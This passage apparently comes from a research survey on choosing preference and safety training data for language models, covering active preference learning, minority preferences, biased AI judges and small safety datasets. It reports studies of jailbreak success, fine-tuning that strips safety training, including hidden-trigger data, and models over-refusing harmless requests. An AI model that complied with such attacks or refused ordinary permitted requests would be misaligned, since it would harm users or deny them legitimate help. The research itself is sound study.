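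Pooling labels causes an error that depends on the minority's share of the labels and on how much its preferences differ from the majority's. This is separate from the error caused by having few labels, which shrinks as the number grows. None of these experiments varied the number of labels while holding each group's share fixed, so the case for treating the two errors as separate is mainly theoretical.

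If a developer pools labels and keeps a random tenth of them, the minority's share stays at about 10% and the expected reward gap stays at about 2.2. The model trained on fewer labels is about as bad for the minority as the one trained on all of them, so comparing the two would show little or no loss for this group.

Selecting pairs by their labels can make pooling worse for the minority. Suppose a filter removes half of the minority's labels because they look like mistakes and keeps all of the majority's. The minority's share falls from 10% to 5.3%, and the reward gap rises from 2.2 to 2.9. BeeS and Selective DPO could have this effect, since they favor pairs whose labels match the scoring models' preferences.

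When a developer models groups separately instead of pooling their labels, the number of labels from each group matters more. Suppose a minority supplies 100 of 1,000 labels and favors one kind of answer 80% of the time. A separate reward model for that group can estimate this preference with a standard error of 4 points. If the developer randomly cuts the data to a tenth, about ten of the group's labels remain, and the standard error rises to 13 points. Methods that model groups separately therefore lose more from data reduction than a pooled model does, unless the developer buys or keeps more labels from small groups.

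## Whose preferences are labeled when the budget is small

A developer who can't pay to label every possible comparison has to choose which ones people will see. Active preference learning uses a scoring rule to select the comparisons expected to improve the model most. The rule also affects whose preferences enter the data. Most of the evidence is direct, since researchers trained language models or reward models on preference data, but AI judges or simulated people supplied many of the labels.

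### How a rule chooses the next comparison

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes et al., 2024) describes a loop called APL. At each step, the current model answers a large random batch of prompts, and a judge labels the highest-scoring pairs of responses. DPO then trains the original model again on all the labels collected so far. The loop repeats until the label budget runs out.

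APL scores pairs in two stages. It first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about what to write:

$$H(x) \approx -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(y^n\mid x)$$

Here $y^1,\dots,y^N$ are responses sampled from the model. From the remaining prompts, APL keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the two implicit rewards, regardless of which response has the higher reward. If the judge labels the lower-reward response as preferred, DPO makes a large correction. APL raised win rates by 1% to 6% on average, with GPT-4 as the judge and models of about a billion parameters.

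Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and look for pairs on which they disagree. If every model gives even odds, the two responses may be about equally good, but if the models make conflicting predictions, more labels could resolve the disagreement. Like other methods that score each pair separately, this one can select many similar prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) therefore presents BAL-PM, which also favors variety among the prompts. BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection.

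Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the amount of uncertainty is the wrong criterion for choosing which pairs to label. They compute a confidence interval for the reward gap of each pair. If the whole interval lies above or below zero, the better response is already clear, so they use the labels on near ties instead. Favoring near ties is almost the reverse of APL's second stage and of the two new algorithms in Melikidze and colleagues' *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality.

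A rule that concentrates labels on near ties can stop early on questions where a minority disagrees with a clear majority. If the developer estimates each question separately and opinion on the home-loan question splits 90/10, roughly nine labels are enough to identify the majority's answer, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes a tie. A 55/45 split takes about 385. With only nine labels from randomly chosen raters, there is a 39% chance that none comes from the minority, whose answer the homeowner needed.

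Active selection may not even improve average performance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active preference learning (APL) with random selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using judges that ranged from a small classifier to GPT-5. APL did not consistently improve win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long as with random selection. With the small classifier as judge, some models won over 90% of comparisons against their starting version but lost more than 10 points on standard benchmarks.

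APL did make one fragile model more stable. In harmlessness training with a safety-specific judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.6 benchmark points on average under random selection, because some runs collapsed, but lost none under APL. Oh et al. tested only one active method and did not report results by type of user.

### Why the best average can leave a need unmet

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of how to divide a label budget among people. It introduces Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA). The setting has $N$ personas (written user profiles) and $M$ prompts with two fixed responses for each persona. An AI model predicts every persona's choice on every prompt. The developer can replace $B$ of these predictions with true labels and trains on the mixture.

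The supervision utility of persona $i$ measures how accurately the mixture represents that persona:

$$U_i(S) = 1 - \sum_{j\notin S_i}\frac{e_{ij}}{M}, \qquad e_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y_{ij}-\hat p_{ij})^2\big]$$

$S$ is the set of purchased labels, and $S_i$ is the set of prompts with a purchased label from persona $i$. $Y_{ij}$ is 1 if persona $i$ prefers the first response to prompt $j$ and 0 otherwise. $\hat p_{ij}$ is the AI model's predicted probability that $Y_{ij}$ is 1, and $e_{ij}$ is the expected error of that prediction. The error is 0.01 when the model gives the true choice a 90% chance and 0.81 when it gives that choice a 10% chance. A purchased label has no error.

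Maximizing average utility can give no labels to the person with the worst data. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have ten comparisons. Ana's predictions all have an error of 0.5, so her utility, which is one minus her average error, is 0.5. Ben's have an error of 0.9 on three comparisons and zero on the rest, so his utility is 0.73. If only three labels are available, the average rises most when all three go to Ben, because each removes an error of 0.9 instead of 0.5. This raises Ben's utility to 1 and leaves Ana's at 0.5.

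Ding and colleagues prove a related result about requirements that a developer sets in advance. Their proof uses two people with one comparison each, and a budget of one label. For example, suppose the first person's utility is 0.4 and the second's is 0.2, and the developer requires 1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. Labeling the first person's comparison raises their utility to 1, which meets both requirements and gives an average of 0.6. Labeling the second person's comparison instead gives an average of 0.7 but leaves the first person at 0.4. The rule that maximizes the average therefore fails a requirement that could have been met within the budget, and the same construction works for any starting utility between 0 and 1.

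In this proof, the label goes to the person with the worse data, so the theorem is about stated needs, which may differ from the needs of the person who is worst off.

The remedy is to maximize a welfare function instead of the plain average:

$$J(S) = \frac{1}{\rho}\sum_i w_i\,\big(U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho}$$

The weight $w_i$ is $\gamma$ times as large for members of a target group as for everyone else, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. With $\rho = 1$, the formula is a weighted average. At $\rho = 0$, where the formula would divide by zero, a logarithm replaces the power. As $\rho$ falls below 1, a gain counts for more when the person's utility is low. In the example, with equal weights, $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, all three labels go to Ana and a fourth would go to Ben. Ana's utility rises to 0.65, but the average is 0.69 instead of 0.75.

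Ding and colleagues also prove that if the groups don't overlap and the budget can meet every group's need, there are weights for which a weighted average leads to an allocation that meets them all. But they compute those weights from the true errors, which nobody knows before buying the labels.

WAPA estimates the errors with other AI models. If these reference models give a 1 an average probability of $\hat\mu_{ij}$, the expected error of the original prediction is

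$$s_{ij} = \hat\mu_{ij}(1-\hat p_{ij})^2 + (1-\hat\mu_{ij})\,\hat p_{ij}^2$$

and the welfare gain from buying the label is approximately

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \frac{s_{ij}}{M}\times w_i \times \big(\hat U_i(S)+\varepsilon\big)^{\rho-1}$$

The greedy algorithm picks the label with the largest gain, updates that persona's estimated utility and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that it finds the best combination of labels, which greedy methods often miss. A label for one persona doesn't change the gains for other personas, and the gains for any single persona only shrink as labels accumulate, so an early choice never rules out a better set.

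The guarantee applies to estimated welfare. Suppose the AI model assigns the ordinary mortgage answer a 90% probability for a homeowner who avoids interest, so the true error is 0.81. If the reference models average 30%, WAPA estimates an error of 0.57 and will probably request the label. If the reference models also average 90%, the estimate is only 0.09, and the homeowner appears well represented.

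### Results with a fifth of the labels

Ding and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the predictions and three larger models as references. A random tenth of the personas formed the target group. The table shows utility, in percent, at a 20% label budget, averaged over four regional collections of personas (Africa, Asia, North America and Europe). The lowest 10% are the personas with the worst data under each method.

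| Method | All personas | Lowest 10% | Target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No true labels | 81.6 | 77.5 | 81.3 |
| APL | 82.6 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Random | 85.3 | 82.0 | 85.1 |
| Entropy | 86.5 | 82.2 | 86.1 |
| BAL-PM | 86.7 | 83.2 | 86.4 |
| WAPA, plain average ($\gamma=1$, $\rho=1$) | 90.1 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
| WAPA, target priority ($\gamma=2$, $\rho=-5$) | 90.0 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
| Best possible with target priority | 96.6 | 94.8 | 99.5 |

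Entropy selection, which labels the pairs the AI model is least certain about, beat random selection by 1.2 points on average but by only 0.2 points for the 10% of people whose preferences the model predicts worst. This is probably because the model is confidently wrong about those people, so the method rarely selects their pairs. APL did worse than random selection because it picks the pairs the model is most certain about, and most of those predictions are already right. This is a harsh test for APL, which is meant to speed up training rather than correct existing labels.

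The version of WAPA that maximizes the plain average did slightly better for the lowest 10% than the version meant to protect people with poor data. Most of the benefit therefore came from better estimates of where the AI labels were wrong. Changing $\rho$ alone from 1 to −5 raised the utility of the lowest 10% by less than 0.3 points. The theorem shows that an average can leave someone out, but in these collections this rarely happened to a degree that the welfare formula could correct.

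Group weights had a much larger effect. With $\rho = 1$, doubling $\gamma$ raised the target group's utility by 9 to 10 points, but more than a third of the budget went to a tenth of the personas. Average utility fell, as did utility for the lowest 10%.

Ding and colleagues then trained models with DPO on each mixture and tested how well they predicted preferences on new comparisons. With a fifth of the true labels, WAPA with target priority achieved on average 75% to 86% of the improvement gained by switching from all-AI to all-true labels, compared with 50% to 59% for BAL-PM and 40% to 49% for entropy. The absolute differences are small. WAPA led BAL-PM by 0.3 to 0.5 points on average and by 0.7 to 1.3 points for the lowest 10%. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the welfare settings, no result for personas in the training data changed by more than 0.13 points, so a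 developer's choice of whom to favor had almost no effect after training.

All of these personas and their preferences are synthetic. Another test used questions from real opinion surveys, but it covered only label selection and did not train a model. In a small human evaluation, 13 raters ranked responses by how well each one suited a given profile. WAPA's average rank was 2.30, close to the 2.31 for training on all true labels and better than the 2.75 for random selection. The raters were judging what would suit someone else, and the 96 cases were not a representative sample.

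### Where AI labels err

WAPA saves money by having an AI model provide four fifths of the labels. At $5 per human label and half a cent per AI label, both within Lambert's price ranges, 10,000 comparisons cost $50,000 if people label them all and about $10,040 if people label a fifth.

The errors in the cheap labels fall unevenly. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared 23 open models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate a text was on a five-point scale. They measured the similarity between a model's probabilities $p$ for the five points and the ratings $q$ of a demographic group:

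$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{4}$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the share of ratings that would have to move to make the two distributions equal, multiplied by the number of steps they move. For instruction-tuned models, similarity averaged 0.047 lower for Black raters than for white raters, which is equivalent to misplacing a further 19% of the ratings by one step. The gap shrank when Occhipinti and colleagues gave each group the same number of raters per text, but the order of the groups did not change.

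The models also matched college-educated raters best. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), language models predicted which of two options a citizen would choose, and all of them were more accurate for people with a college education. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) finds that models' judgments of what is legally reasonable are more like those of white, male, older and more educated people. Results for gender are inconsistent. Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no gap, and in the study of citizens' choices, some models predicted women's choices better and others predicted men's better.

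Telling the judge whose view to take can make its ratings less similar to that group's. Black raters scored comments 0.052 higher for offensiveness than the average rater, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt described a Black rater, instruction-tuned models raised their scores by 0.080, about 50% more than the actual difference. Women's ratings hardly differed from the average, yet a female profile raised the models' scores by 0.039. Adding the profile lowered the models' similarity on offensiveness by 0.074 for Black raters and 0.035 for women. The same profiles helped every group when the model had no instruction tuning.

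These tasks involve rating one text, not comparing two responses, so the size of the errors may differ for preference pairs. But WAPA also gets its predictions from an instruction-tuned model with a profile in its prompt, and adding profiles to the prompts of such models moved their ratings further from those of Black raters and women.

### Selection can bring out a judge's bias

A developer can compare an AI judge with people on a sample and correct the judge's average error. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that active selection can undo the correction. Suppose a judge overrates formal answers by 10 points on technical questions and underrates them by 10 points on personal ones. In a sample with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel. If the selection rule then picks technical questions 80% of the time, the labels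 overrate formal answers by 6 points on average.

The general formula is

$$b_{\text{selected}} = b_{\text{sample}} + \mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\big[(\omega(z)-1)\,\delta(z)\,X(z)\big]$$

For a comparison $z$, $\delta$ is the judge's probability of preferring the first response minus the human probability, $X$ describes how the two responses differ, and $\omega$ is the comparison's frequency in the selected data divided by its frequency in the sample. The result $b$ is the bias that reaches the reward model. Selection can make this bias positive or negative even if it is zero in the sample.

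The method of Du and colleagues, NAOD, models the human reward and the judge's bias together. It values a comparison by the information about human preferences that is left once the bias has to be estimated too:

$$I_{\text{eff}} = A - C D^{-1} C^\top$$

$A$ is the information about the human reward if the bias were known, $D$ is the information about the bias, and $C$ measures how much the two overlap. A label that could equally well reflect the reward or the bias gets little weight. NAOD also gives more weight to errors that would change the final model's responses.

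Du and colleagues tested the method with 17 AI judges and archived votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They used 32 to 512 new human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. The main measure was regret, the gap between the response probabilities implied by the learned reward and those implied by a reward fitted to human votes. Average regret, in units of 0.001, was 1.99 for NAOD, 2.81 for the same design without the adjustment for bias, 4.88 for random selection and 13.42 for selection by entropy. The starting model's regret was 8.86, so collecting labels by entropy was worse than collecting none.

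The practical gain is uncertain, because accuracy in predicting human votes was 58.3% with NAOD and 58.2% with random selection. NAOD also needed 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and AI labels to learn each judge's bias. In a synthetic experiment with little such history, the unadjusted design did better than NAOD. Even a perfect correction would only make the judge match the pooled votes of all users.

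### Agreement counts for more than the number of labels

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against relying on more labels from a person to fix a model's poor predictions for that person. Perspectivist models predict each person's own ratings instead of one correct answer. The researchers trained 15 such algorithms on 46 English datasets, then related the error for each rater to how often the rater disagreed with others and what share of the texts the rater had left unrated.

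A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement was associated with a 0.025 increase in squared error, measured as a fraction of the squared rating range. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of unrated texts was associated with an increase of only 0.001, which was not statistically significant ($p = 0.158$, 95% confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003). Even the upper end of that interval is only about an eighth of the increase associated with disagreement.

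One explanation is that these algorithms learn about each rater partly from other raters' labels. A person who usually agrees with others can contribute ten labels and still benefit from thousands of theirs, but those labels help much less in predicting a dissenter. Some dissenters may also be inconsistent, and more labels would not make them predictable.

The finding applies only indirectly to alignment because the algorithms are mostly recommender-style models and text classifiers, and the data are ratings of texts rather than comparisons of chatbot responses. Lowmanstone and colleagues also did not test the effect of adding or removing labels. Their regression estimates one effect of label count for all raters, so it could miss a benefit limited to dissenters. WAPA is more promising than collecting more labels across the board because it collects them where errors are expected.

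### When all the candidate responses are alike

No choice of raters helps if the response someone wants is never among the candidates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular reply.

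Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses that reflected different values on two scales from the World Values Survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Preferences varied widely within every country. In English, all 21 language models tested gave responses almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

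Developers usually get candidates by sampling several responses independently. Sets of four included at least one traditional response for only 15% of prompts and at least one survival-oriented response for 30%. If every prompt were alike, a 15% rate would mean that about 4% of single responses were traditional. At that 15% rate, a developer with 1,000 prompts would have about 850 on which a person with traditional values could not choose a traditional response, however many raters labeled them.

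The remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking a single model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values". Although the request did not name traditional or survival values, the share of prompts with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response rose from 30% to 53%.

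The researchers tested whether negatively correlated candidate responses help training by trying to steer two Llama models toward each of the four values, using prompts from the PRISM dataset. A GPT-4o judge chose the response closer to the intended value and later compared the trained models with the originals. Models fine-tuned on independently sampled responses won close to 50% of these comparisons, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. The win rate rose to about 70% to 90% when the candidates were negatively correlated, although they all came from one model. Using the same judge throughout makes the comparison between candidate sets fair, but nobody who holds these values rated the trained models.

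Zhang and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people labeled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree. The sampling method still leaves gaps. Four in ten test prompts had no traditional response among their candidates, and a single request for diverse values may not produce an answer as specific as one suggesting an interest-free home loan. A developer who knows that some users need such an answer can write it and add it to the candidates before paying people to compare them.

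## Safety edge cases when safety examples are few

Many safety datasets for fine-tuning are small, ranging from a single example to a few thousand. Most of the evidence about them comes from researchers who fine-tuned language models on such datasets and tested the responses. Few studies compare a whole safety dataset with a part of it.

### Why a standard test misses the edge cases

Three kinds of request are difficult for a model with little safety training. A request may belong to a harm category that is absent from the training data, such as election fraud when all the examples concern violence, drugs and hacking. Its harmful intent may only be implied, as when someone who has written about wanting revenge on his former partner asks when she usually leaves work. Or it may look harmful but be harmless, such as a question about which household cleaners are dangerous to mix.

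Standard harmful-request tests contain few or no safety edge cases. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, consists of 520 openly harmful instructions. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, so a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

Suppose a safety set consists of 100 openly harmful requests about violence, drugs and hacking, each with a refusal. Several rules fit all 100 examples equally well:

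| Rule the model might learn | Open request, familiar category | Open request, new category | Implied intent | Harmless but alarming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Refuse if the words are alarming | Right | Depends on wording | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refuse anything about the three topics | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Refuse if the answer would probably enable harm | Right | Right | Right | Right |

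A test made up of open requests in familiar categories can't distinguish between these rules. Real models probably learn a mixture of them, helped by what they learned about harm during pretraining.

### Early results with small safety sets

LIMA's training data included 13 safety examples whose responses partly or fully declined the request and explained why. Zhou and colleagues found that the trained model refused, for example, to give out a celebrity's address, but did worse when the malice was implicit. It responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts, a sample so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%. These few responses suggest a weakness on implicit malice but are not enough to measure it reliably.

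In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 13 billion parameters on 20,000 general instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially.

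When trained with 2,000 safety examples, the same model was overly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts from XSTest, a test of over-refusal with questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". This problem did not show up in general benchmarks. The win rate on part of AlpacaEval was 30.2% without safety examples and 33.0% with 2,000, and accuracy on the reading test BoolQ stayed at 77%. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model became too cautious because the training set had too few harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

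The form of the examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. A small set of examples that covers a hazard in one form may therefore fail to teach refusal when the same hazard appears in another.

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap between text and images in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They fine-tuned LLaVA, a model that takes both images and text, on Bianchi and colleagues' text-only safety data. This reduced attack success on AdvBench from 6.5% to zero, but on harmful instructions about harmless images it reduced attack success only from 87.5% to 85.1%. Fine-tuning on VLGuard, the paper's new safety dataset of 2,000 images with about 3,000 instructions and responses, reduced attack success on those instructions to 0.9%.

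To test an unseen harm category, Zong and colleagues trained on 500 VLGuard images with all the privacy examples removed, plus 5,000 ordinary examples. The model still refused every privacy-related request in the unsafe test set. This is encouraging, but it covers only one category, and the language model inside LLaVA already had some safety behavior, so the training may have revived existing knowledge about privacy. The test set has 442 unsafe images across all categories. If a quarter of them concerned privacy, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%.

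Increasing the safety data from 100 to 2,000 examples made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It helped little with openly harmful requests, for which a small number of examples was already enough. Unlike Bianchi and colleagues, Zong and colleagues saw no large rise in over-refusal with more safety data, probably because each training set also included the 5,000 ordinary examples. Without these, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered dropped from 91.2% to 41.6%, while its average on general vision benchmarks stayed at about 61.5%. Adding them back raised the share to 80.8%.

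### Spreading a small budget over many harms

If a harm category makes up 1% of a safety dataset, a random sample of 150 examples has a 22% chance of missing it. Dividing the 150 equally among 14 categories gives each about 11 examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested whether equal division helps. They used a language model to assign harm categories to the 2,483 examples in Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They then added safety samples of different sizes to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each mixture.

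They scored harmfulness from 0 to 4 on 700 harmful prompts in 14 categories, and measured the percentage of attacks that succeeded on SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark. Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 and about 58% of attacks succeeded. In the table, "refusals only" means a sample balanced by category that contained only refusals of harmful requests, not other kinds of safe response.

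| Safety examples | Harm: random | Harm: by category | Harm: refusals only | Attacks: random | Attacks: by category | Attacks: refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 | 50.73 | 49.49 | 46.94 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 27.39 | 23.40 | 20.39 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 10.54 | 10.69 | 9.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 7.12 | 6.37 | 6.25 |

With 150 examples, sampling by category lowered the harm score by 0.16 more than random sampling did, though the margins of error (±0.06 and ±0.11) barely overlap. Results also varied less with category sampling. Its margin of error on SALAD-Bench was 1.1 points, compared with 3.7 for random sampling. By 350 examples, random sampling did about as well, presumably because the samples covered most categories.

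These results are averages over all 14 categories, so they don't show whether the rarest categories improved. Pham and colleagues did not hold any category out of training, and they leave hidden intent to future work. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with sample size under all four sampling methods they checked.

Picking the most typical examples in each category gave a harm score of 1.23 with 150 examples, better than a random sample. With 1,000 examples, it did slightly worse than random on both measures, and 8.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.1% for the random sample. This may be because the most typical examples of a harm leave out its unusual forms, but the difference comes from a single run.

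Categories are also a coarse way to measure coverage. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one concept. They treated a feature as safety-related if it was active more often on safety prompts than on general ones. Their method adds one prompt $x$ at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

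$$\frac{\text{number of safety features that } x \text{ adds to the set}}{\text{number of words in } x}$$

Each feature counts only once, so a feature for a rare hazard adds as much as one for a common hazard. A set of 1,200 prompts chosen this way covered 91.7% of the features that a language model had labeled as safety-related, compared with 70.8% for a random set.

With 1,200 examples from another dataset, the method produced unsafe responses to 10.0% of SALAD-Bench jailbreaks, compared with 19.7% for random selection. On HarmEval, a test of plain harmful requests, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 1.7%. Without the division by length, the method favored long prompts, many of them jailbreaks, and the HarmEval rate rose to 5.8%. So covering more features doesn't guarantee better behavior if the chosen prompts are too similar in form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a set this small may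 still cover some extreme scenarios poorly.

### Restoring safety with one example

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training, especially if the new data include harmful examples. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) report that a single safety example can fully restore it. They fine-tuned several safety-trained models on 100 harmful examples, then trained each model for ten passes on one example that paired a general request to get around security checks with a short refusal. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

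| Model | Original | After harmful training | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

Full restoration thus means returning to about the original level, which was far from zero for Mistral and Qwen. The team used ten examples for GPT-4.1, the minimum for OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models' performance on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for hardly changed.

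Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing gradients, as LESS does to select data. They compared the main directions $U$ of the gradient from one safety example with the main directions $\bar U$ of the average gradient from the full set of safety examples:

$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^\top \bar U \rVert_F^2}{\min(\text{rank}\,U,\ \text{rank}\,\bar U)}$$

The overlap $\phi$ is 0 if the two sets of directions have nothing in common and 1 if one set contains the other. Across three general refusals and four models, it ranged from 0.75 to 0.94, so one refusal pushes a model in much the same direction as many refusals do.

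This makes the repair plausible, but the comparison set contained only harmful requests with refusals. A high overlap therefore shows that refusals resemble one another, but doesn't establish that one refusal teaches a model which requests to refuse. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the parameters directly along the safety direction. This restored safety, but the model began to reject harmless requests when they moved them more than about 1.2 times as far as the standard correction.

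Their tests cover few of the edge cases. The safety benchmarks, HEx-PHI and AdvBench, contain malicious instructions, and no separate test covered implied intent, rare harm categories or other languages. The usefulness tests covered database queries, math, summarization, general knowledge and conversation, but not over-refusal, which XSTest measures. Some of the harmful training data taught models to respond to a hidden trigger or to begin with a false refusal. A single safety example repaired these models too, but those problems differ from an ordinary request with unstated intent.

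One experiment hints at gaps between harm categories. Zhang and colleagues repaired Llama 2 7B with a single refusal from one category instead of a general refusal. After a refusal about illegal activity, 0.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 15.2% after one about personalized financial advice and 16.4% after one about malware. They don't report which categories the remaining successful attacks came from. The general refusal left no successful attacks among the 330 HEx-PHI prompts, but a sample that size can't rule out a failure rate of up to about 0.9%.

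The method repairs a model that already had extensive safety training, so its success is not evidence that a developer could replace that training with one or a few examples.

### What is lost when a safety set shrinks

Li and colleagues directly compared full and reduced safety data by fine-tuning two models, based on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B, on two full datasets and on random subsets of 2,400 examples. TRIDENT-Edge has 19,000 examples, none of which are harmless requests that look harmful. WildJailbreak has 262,000 and includes many such requests. The first three results columns show the percentage of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response, and the last two show the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused. OKTest is another set of harmless prompts with sensitive wording.

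| Model and data | HarmEval | S-Eval jailbreaks | SALAD-Bench jailbreaks | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, TRIDENT-Edge, full | 0.7 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 59.2 | 15.7 |
| Llama, TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 | 56.4 | 18.9 |
| Llama, WildJailbreak, full | 1.8 | 23.3 | 14.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Llama, WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 2.0 | 32.1 | 33.1 | 12.4 | 23.7 |
| Qwen, TRIDENT-Edge, full | 0.6 | 8.8 | 2.3 | 41.2 | 9.4 |
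| Qwen, TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 0.6 | 13.4 | 6.8 | 33.6 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak, full | 1.8 | 24.8 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, WildJailbreak, 2,400 | 0.6 | 27.6 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 18.0 |

The reduced sets did about as well as the full ones on HarmEval, and once slightly better, but they did worse on jailbreaks in seven of eight comparisons. The loss was largest with Llama and WildJailbreak, where the rate of unsafe responses to SALAD-Bench jailbreaks more than doubled while the HarmEval rate rose by only 0.2 points. A developer who relied on HarmEval would have concluded that less than 1% of the data was enough.

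Over-refusal rose when the subset lost examples that teach models to answer harmless requests. With WildJailbreak, refusals of harmless requests increased in nine of ten comparisons (five tests with each model). With TRIDENT-Edge, which had no such examples, XSTest refusals fell slightly in both models.

These results are some of the best evidence that reducing safety data can harm edge cases while scores on a standard test look fine. However, Li and colleagues report only one random subset per setting with no margin of error, and models trained on less data also received fewer updates. Jailbreaks are also only a partial substitute for requests with implied intent. People who write jailbreaks disguise a harmful request on purpose, while the person asking about a former partner's schedule may just not have mentioned the reason.

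### Over-refusal and the mix of examples

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes over-refusal to the way safety training often suppresses harmful responses. Models learn to refuse too broadly, so they also refuse harmless requests that share surface cues with harmful ones. Harmless training examples can narrow what models refuse, but they need to resemble the harmful examples. When the researchers used less similar harmless examples, models refused more harmless requests, although fewer attacks succeeded.

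Li and colleagues' Llama experiments show how much the mix of examples matters when the size of the set is fixed. Each set below has 2,400 examples, and the figures are average percentages across several benchmarks.

| Training set | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety examples only | 2.1 | 56.5 | 60.3 |
| Harmless lookalikes only | 27.4 | 18.1 | 77.0 |
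| Half of each | 4.4 | 27.7 | 82.3 |

F1 combines the unsafe rate $u$ and the over-refusal rate $o$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2(1-u)(1-o)}{(1-u)+(1-o)}$$

A model that refuses everything scores zero, which corrects the main flaw of the attack success rate. But the formula gives refusing a harmless request the same weight as responding unsafely to a harmful one, however common or severe each error is. Suppose 1,000 people ask sensitive questions and ten of them mean harm. At the rates in the table, the model trained only on safety examples would turn away 559 harmless users, and the model trained on half of each would turn away 274. The expected number of harmful users who get an unsafe response would rise from 0.2 to 0.4. Whether the second model is better depends on how bad those responses could be.

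The tradeoff was less favorable with Qwen. The mixed set had the best F1 of the eight sets Li and colleagues tested, but the model trained on it responded unsafely to 16.3% of the plain harmful requests in S-Eval, compared with 3.9% for the random subset of TRIDENT-Edge. F1 rose because refusals of harmless requests fell by far more than unsafe responses increased.

In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) searched for a good mix of training examples under a fixed budget of one million tokens. They drew the examples from three pools: conversations with harmful requests, harmless borderline requests, and general instructions. After each training run, a program scored the model on small categories of prompts, and an AI agent used the failures to adjust the next mix. Every run started from the same Llama 3.1 8B model. The table compares results from the final mix and a random mix, in percent.

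| Model | Attack success, average of three tests | XSTest refusals | OKTest refusals | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.7 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 | 11.0 | 68.5 |
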